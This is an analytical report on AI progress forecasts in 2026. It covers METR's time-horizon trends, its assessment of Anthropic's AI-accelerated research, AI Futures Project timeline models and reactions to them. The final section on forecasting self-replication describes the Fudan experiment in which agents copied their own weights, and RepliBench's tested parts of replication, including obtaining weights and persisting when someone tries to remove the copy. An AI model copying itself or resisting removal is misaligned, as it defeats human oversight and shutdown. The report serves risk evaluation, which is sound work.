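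The early-2026 forecast that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months was based on comparing their growth with that of training compute. Before 2024, both grew about three- or fourfold a year. Time horizons then began growing faster, but compute did not, and the forecast attributed the difference mainly to the cheap expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and be complete in 2027.

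METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet, but individual results are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and the best public models reached 27 hours by November. That would be a doubling every eight months, or about every five with METR's correction for overestimated long tasks. The 3.6-month estimate is better evidence, because METR changed its tasks between the two results and the February result was very imprecise. The forecast for 2026 has probably failed, and it is too early to judge the one for 2027.

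Its explanation could still be right. Gains from expanding reinforcement learning may have started to fade while better pretraining or help from AI systems made up the difference. Even a temporary speed-up brings dates forward permanently. After two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months are about ten times as long as horizons that double every seven months, and growth at the slower rate would need another two years to reach the same length.

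### How successive S-curves can keep an exponential going

Computer chips continued to improve in this way, as new methods took over from old ones that were levelling off. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead, and programmers moved heavy calculations to parallel processors, including the graphics chips that later trained AI models. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing throughout.

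Bloom and colleagues, whom Tadepalli cites, calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at a steady exponential rate because research effort grew rapidly as the problem got harder. AI developers could likewise increase their effort by hiring, running more experiments, or getting AI systems to do more of the research.

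People cite chips because their growth continued, which makes them a favourable example. Airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, although engineers had many reasons to make them faster. Past successful replacements make another more likely, but don't guarantee that it will arrive in time.

Growth would stop only if current methods stopped yielding enough improvement before researchers found a replacement and if research effort was no longer growing fast enough to find one soon. A chip shortage could cause both if it restricted experiments as well as training. The clearest warning would be a fall in efficiency gains while developers were still adding staff and compute, because it would mean the extra effort no longer made up for problems getting harder.

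### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems that do AI research could increase research effort much faster than hiring can. METR examined how far this has already happened in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it reviewed, which also includes pretraining and reinforcement-learning metrics and forecasts for a future model.

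The access had limits. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

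Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on that index in a year as in the previous two. The table shows how much the figure depends on the analysis.

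| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the row below it comes largely from different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure with all developers is lower, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public data alone would therefore support a modest acceleration about as well as a doubling.

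METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would supply about 0.8 of the increase. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon.

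METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

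### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows at its usual rate, efficiency must supply all the extra progress. On the baseline in Anthropic's policy, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

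Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, making efficiency gains two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that this speedup would currently take about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree. These figures make it plausible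 that AI has increased research labour several-fold, but they are too imprecise to show whether the increase is threefold or tenfold.

The needed increase in labour is smaller if Anthropic also expanded its experiments. METR's finding on training compute leaves room for this, because developers use separate compute for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

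software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubled effective labour and Anthropic doubled research compute to match, progress would double, and labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% puts AI's share at 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half.

The split between AI labour and research compute matters for a forecast, even if AI could be said to have caused the whole increase by making the extra experiments worthwhile. AI labour could grow with each new model, while research compute can grow only as fast as developers can buy chips or divert them from other uses.

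A third explanation, which requires no feedback from AI, is that Anthropic may have received the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, responds to METR's report by separating the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's showed no break then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

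This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers, since OpenAI would have sped up before the period began. But METR reached its 80% estimate after seeing evidence that was unavailable to nostalgebraist. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be harder to explain by reinforcement learning arriving late.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that may show such an acceleration: the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had held out from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

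The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model has to choose from. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity falls by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 14% a year at the later one. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute produces ever smaller reductions in loss, so a sevenfold acceleration needs some other explanation.

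gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and used compute it already had, with no unusual help from AI.

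The numbers are consistent with gw's explanation that OpenAI is catching up after a stall. At 0.022 a year, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. If nearly all of that came before a two-year stall, the normal rate was about 0.055 a year, and OpenAI missed a reduction of about 0.11 during the stall. Nine months at the new rate would reduce loss by 0.12, about the same amount. But this requires almost no progress during the stall, and the published slopes don't show whether that happened. If gw is right, the decline should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has caught up. Continued improvement at the new rate would instead favour faster research as the explanation.

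Capability indices also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a 5 December note in which METR researchers hypothesise that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Benchmark scores depend partly on how much a model gains by reasoning at length, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it is a poor measure of total progress even when it is a good measure of pretraining.

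### When AI research could sustain its own acceleration

AI can speed up research for a while without starting self-sustaining growth. Each advance makes AI researchers more productive, but the remaining problems are harder. Tadepalli's October 2026 model compares the strength of these two effects when the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

The model treats capability as the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Tasks are complementary, so the ones that still need people hold back the whole. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do is

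maximum research = human research × (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Automating half the tasks then allows at most about six times as much research as people could do alone, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. But automation without greater efficiency only spreads the same compute over more tasks. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to do the work of 500 more, it can't exceed the output of 1,500 people, however many tasks AI can do.

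Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must exceed 1, because otherwise each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round requires.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
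| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The lower return eventually determines the growth rate. With a return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%. With a return of 2.52, the growth rate would nearly triple, and with 0.45 it would fall by about a third. In simulations that varied all the inputs, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Acceleration was sustained in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

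The 49% is not a forecast for the industry, because the model holds the stock of chips fixed while developers are still buying more. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. It estimates capability from METR's time horizons, and it is uncertain what those horizons mean for real research. The comparison between capability and efficiency is more useful, because it suggests that a faster rise in time horizons would do little to settle the question.

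Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for all other inputs combined. Anthropic gave METR its estimates of algorithmic progress, but Bot Mutiny lists them among the evidence METR could not describe publicly.

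## From test scores to autonomous AI research

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast time horizons would grow would still have to decide how long a horizon AI systems need before they can take over a research team's work. Forecasting danger from test scores requires this kind of conversion, which is usually supported by much less evidence than the trend itself. For research automation, the threshold developers watch most closely, the forecaster has to estimate how much real laboratory work a system with a given score could do, how much that would raise researchers' output, and how much the extra output would speed up progress. Cotra's guess that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the research labour covers only the last step.

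Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours and an AI system completes half of such tasks, so its 50% time horizon is four hours. The researcher spends 20 minutes writing instructions and 40 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. Each task then takes the researcher an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours, so the researcher works a third faster. If checking takes 100 minutes, the average is four hours and the AI saves no time, although its horizon hasn't changed.

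In January 2026 one of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote a clarification for METR about what the results do not show. The author explained that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require records of how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take more human labour to repair. Some work isn't worth handing to the AI until it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

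### What the tasks leave out

METR's original tasks are self-contained and automatically scored. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it. By contrast, a researcher at an AI company shares scarce chips with colleagues and chooses experiments whose value may not become clear for months.

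Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR points out in its clarification that most projects that take people months involve collaboration. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it could not tell from its data which was true.

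In Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", or features that make real work harder than a test, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that result should have been METR's main finding. He also objects to the human timings. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the range above one minute, METR had timings from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. The people who made them were recruited mainly through METR staff's professional network and paid by the hour.

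On METR's own software, a project's regular maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, and a company's researchers are more like maintainers. If the same gap applied to METR's newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an experienced insider's work. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings lower, or 8 to 15 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

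METR replies that the trend can be right even if the levels are wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. If that continues, using unrealistic tasks makes a forecast too early by a fixed number of months. Witkin answers that the errors vary with task length. Specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case timing specialists would flatten the curve. But in METR's recordings, people spent 25 to 75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which suggests an error in the opposite direction. Removing that overhead would shorten the short tasks most and make the curve steeper. Nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

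The length of the time horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR's follow-up studies found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones on tasks that require using a computer by sight. That gap is less of an obstacle to automating AI research, which people do mostly in text and code, than to automating office work in general.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, see a more general problem with benchmarks. A bar exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models have in abundance, and barely tests a lawyer's practical work, which is much harder to put into a standardized exam. On this view, AI improves fastest on the tests that least resemble the job, so even a correct slope on METR's tasks could mislead forecasters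 about progress on real work.

### Tasks that require judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that bear on this objection. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of research that developers find it hard to train models for with reinforcement learning, because the right answer is unclear or takes a long time to confirm.

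Models are still improving at evaluation design. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can evidently clear that bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

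Results on research judgement depend on whether someone can check the answer. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. A model could therefore match experts at predicting which of two experiments will work and still be poor at proposing experiments its colleagues would want to run.

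### How the AI Futures Project turns scores into dates

The AI Futures Project publishes how it converts test scores into dates, so readers can see which assumptions produce its forecasts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before full research automation, because the company would still need people to decide what to investigate.

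At first, the group's model defined the requirement as a time horizon at 80% success. It calculated how much effective compute an AI would need to reach that horizon, then simulated how quickly developers would get there, allowing for help from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used a median requirement of three years until April 2026, when he lowered it to one year. The measurements stop far below either figure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. A working year of 2,000 hours is 250 times as long as an eight-hour task.

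Other requirements seem about as reasonable. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that ten years should be enough, because a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming never does more than that. The group's modelling has also used 125 years. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The model's setting for how fast the doubling time shrinks matters even more, since METR notes that changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

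In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the requirement. They described the horizon method as having "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

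waiting time = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, so the milestone arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other values from the update.

| Input changed | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
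|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift now has little effect on the forecast date, which is an advantage over the horizon method. The uncertainty comes instead from present uplift, where estimates range from 1.04 to 4 and give dates 31 months apart. The low figure comes from a METR study that put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimates were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff and may be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

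The growth rate is just as uncertain. The figure from Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among about 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. After allowing for the later model being unusually strong, the group estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

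The other new method uses revenue. Leading AI companies' annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so the group extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the AI safety researcher, Patel asks why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. That autumn, a forecaster who relied on revenue alone would have moved the date later, while the other evidence was moving it earlier.

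All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

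### Dates that moved later and then earlier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a year in which AI systems become superhuman coders, then superhuman researchers, then superintelligent, all within months. The title gives the most likely year rather than the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

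| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help expected from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
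| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The dates are for the Automated Coder unless the table gives another milestone. A superhuman coder is a somewhat higher bar, so the table understates how much later Lifland's date moved during 2025.

The original timeline model had met strong criticism by then. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal disputed the scenario's presentation as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, and thought most of the objections still applied after a revision in June 2025. Lifland hadn't fully trusted the model either. Its estimate for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 because the model might be missing something. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more right.

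The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December and predicted full coding automation three to five years later. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted that estimate more than it contradicted any other part of the model.

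The forecast dates moved earlier again in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's revised tasks and added new models. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the required horizon from three years to one. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of the three-year requirement. If growth is a plain exponential, the shorter doubling time makes the date about 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it another six months earlier. Some of the April revision reflected METR's change of tasks rather than faster progress.

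In August, the group changed its method more than its dates. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a range of January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029. The three ranges start within five months of each other, and the forecasters disagree mostly about how long a delay could last. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier publications were unclear about this, which makes the forecasts in them harder to score.

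### The speed-up the model did not expect

The November revision was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. The 1.7 follows if AI's share is 80% on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, this is strong evidence against the model. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3, which by the same arithmetic would put AI's contribution at about 1.2. The group also couldn't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

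All its authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and the others expected it later.

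They reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much speed-up each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
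| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just failed an important test. When the group also required those simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The remaining methods are simpler and avoid that problem, but most extend a few months of data from one company, based partly on employees' beliefs about their own productivity. The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors and could not determine why its earlier model had been wrong.

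### How closely events followed *AI 2027*

In the first months after the scenario came out, AI models improved on tests much more slowly than it predicted. A commenter on tdo's page noted in August 2025 that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published, so models had made roughly half the expected gain. The scenario's time-horizon curve for 2025 was also too high.

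The authors have graded their predictions several times since. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August grading left out some older predictions, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025.

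The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was mostly accurate. The estimate that Chinese developers would be about six months behind was also close, since the group found a gap of about seven. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Leading American companies were also not secure against AI agents at the level the scenario described. The largest numerical error was about public opinion, as the survey the group had chosen showed no rise in the importance people attached to AI.

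By November, the group interpreted METR's assessment as showing that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the speed-up had been far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. AI may have become much more useful to researchers within a few months, or estimates of the speed-up may be too uncertain to show whether the scenario is ahead or behind. The record on benchmarks and politics suggests that the scenario got the direction right but was somewhat too fast. The claim that reality has overtaken it depends on one estimate at one company.

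### Forecasts in November 2026

Several other people revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. Their dates sound further apart than they are, because the events and conditions differ.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence by November 2027, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% |
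| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | The same researcher in 2027 | Under 50%, "but not so far under" |
| Patel, according to Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. His forecast was for systems much better than people at almost everything, which is a higher bar than matching top experts, and his deadline was slightly earlier. Both differences would lower his probability, so he may largely agree with the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range. He also told Patel that the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

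According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay on the assessment, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". This is a conditional calculation, so it should not be listed as her median forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two claims that the calculation combines. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because it is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster, but he changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far is evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet block all gains from extra labour, though it could still limit progress later. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration does not continue.

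Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report moved people so much, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Because the report influenced these forecasts, they are not independent, and if METR overestimated the acceleration, most of them are too early. Expectations were already high before the report. In April, Chris Painter of METR told a reporter that this was "the first year where it feels like it might be automated this year", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

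Naam makes the most detailed sceptical case. He compares 80% time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's capability index with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own employees' work. Besides the 33-fold gap with OpenAI's internal figure, he finds a 41-fold gap with Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times the internal figures. The internal horizons are therefore only about 12 and 9 minutes.

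Part of the larger gap comes from the inference rather than from the difference between tests and real work. METR's best 50% horizon is 27 hours. At the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, that implies an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours, or roughly 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If test horizons stayed about 33 times as long as real-work horizons, real work would trail the tests by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate, and most forecasts for 2027 would move to 2028 or 2029.

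Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, no fixed delay would correct the forecasts. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no system could complete. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, a model can never reach 80% success at any task length, and a slightly smaller share would keep its measured horizon low for years. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers. A 50% horizon on the same internal work, or a count of how often employees complete the tasks, would show much more clearly whether the low figure is due to the models or the requests.

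## Forecasting self-replication

Forecasters of research automation can extend a measured trend and then argue about how to convert it. Self-replication has hardly any trend to extend, because until recently AI systems would have failed almost every test of the whole ability. Researchers have therefore divided it into parts and test each one separately. To replicate itself, an AI system has to obtain computing power and the money to pay for it, get its own weights, run a copy on the new machines, and keep that copy running when somebody tries to remove it.

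Models improve at these parts gradually, so a forecaster can track each one over time. The forecaster can then calculate a date for self-replication as a whole, and that date depends heavily on whether the parts tend to fail together.

### Ten steps in a row

If replication takes ten steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, then

chance of completing all ten = (success rate of each step)¹⁰

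A chain of ten steps succeeds 3% of the time if each step has a 70% chance of success, 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance, and 74% of the time if each has a 97% chance. The table shows how the chain's success rate would rise over time, assuming that each step fails 30% of the time at the start and that this failure rate halves every six months.

| Months from start | Each step succeeds | All ten succeed |
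|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3% |
| 6 | 85% | 20% |
| 12 | 92.5% | 46% |
| 18 | 96.3% | 68% |
| 24 | 98.1% | 83% |

By the same rule, six months before the start, each step succeeded 40% of the time and the whole chain succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who tested only the whole chain would have seen successes go from none to nearly one in two attempts within eighteen months, even though the individual steps improved at a steady rate.

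Real steps are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. An agent that can retry does much better than the formula implies. Three independent tries at each step raise the success rate per step from 70% to 97%, and the chance of completing the chain from 3% to 76%. But Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks that repeated attempts by the same model usually end the same way, so retrying helps less than this calculation suggests. In a real network, a failed attempt may also alert a defender.

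Steps can also share a cause of failure. Suppose half of all target networks are easy, with each step succeeding 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each step succeeding 45% of the time. The average step succeeds 70% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds in 30% of attempts, nearly all of them on easy networks, instead of the 3% expected if every network had the 70% rate. An attacker who can choose targets would succeed even more often.

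A single weak step has the opposite effect. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and the tenth has a 5% chance, the average is about 90%. Ten steps at 90% would give a 35% chance of completing the whole task, but the true chance is under 5%. An average score is therefore a poor basis for forecasting a date, and the forecaster needs to know which step is weakest.

### The "red line" claim of December 2024

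In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed that AI systems running on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed the self-replication "red line", which several international statements on AI safety had said no system should cross. The systems did make working copies of themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of replication as an agent copying its weights file and starting a new instance of itself.

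The test gave the agent access to the copy's destination, so the agent did not have to break into a computer, pay for one, or keep the copy running after an owner noticed it. The weights were also easy to get, because anyone can download an open-weight model. A closed model would have to take its weights from a developer that guards them. A LessWrong post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, concluded that the work did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, although the system had copied its weights and supporting software and changed its approach when it encountered errors.

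The claim was therefore correct under its own definition, which covered only one of the parts. It established early on that fairly weak models could run a copy of themselves if given a suitable machine. It was little help in forecasting when models would be able to "survive in the wild", as Amodei put it, because that depends mostly on the other parts.

### RepliBench and the trend in the parts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench has 20 families of tasks covering four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining weights, deploying a copy, and persisting. The tasks are simplified, and no test combines them from start to finish.

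In the strongest early result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families, but by a generous measure that counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each one passes by this measure a little over half the time. The success rate on a single attempt is more relevant for a system that gets one chance before someone notices it.

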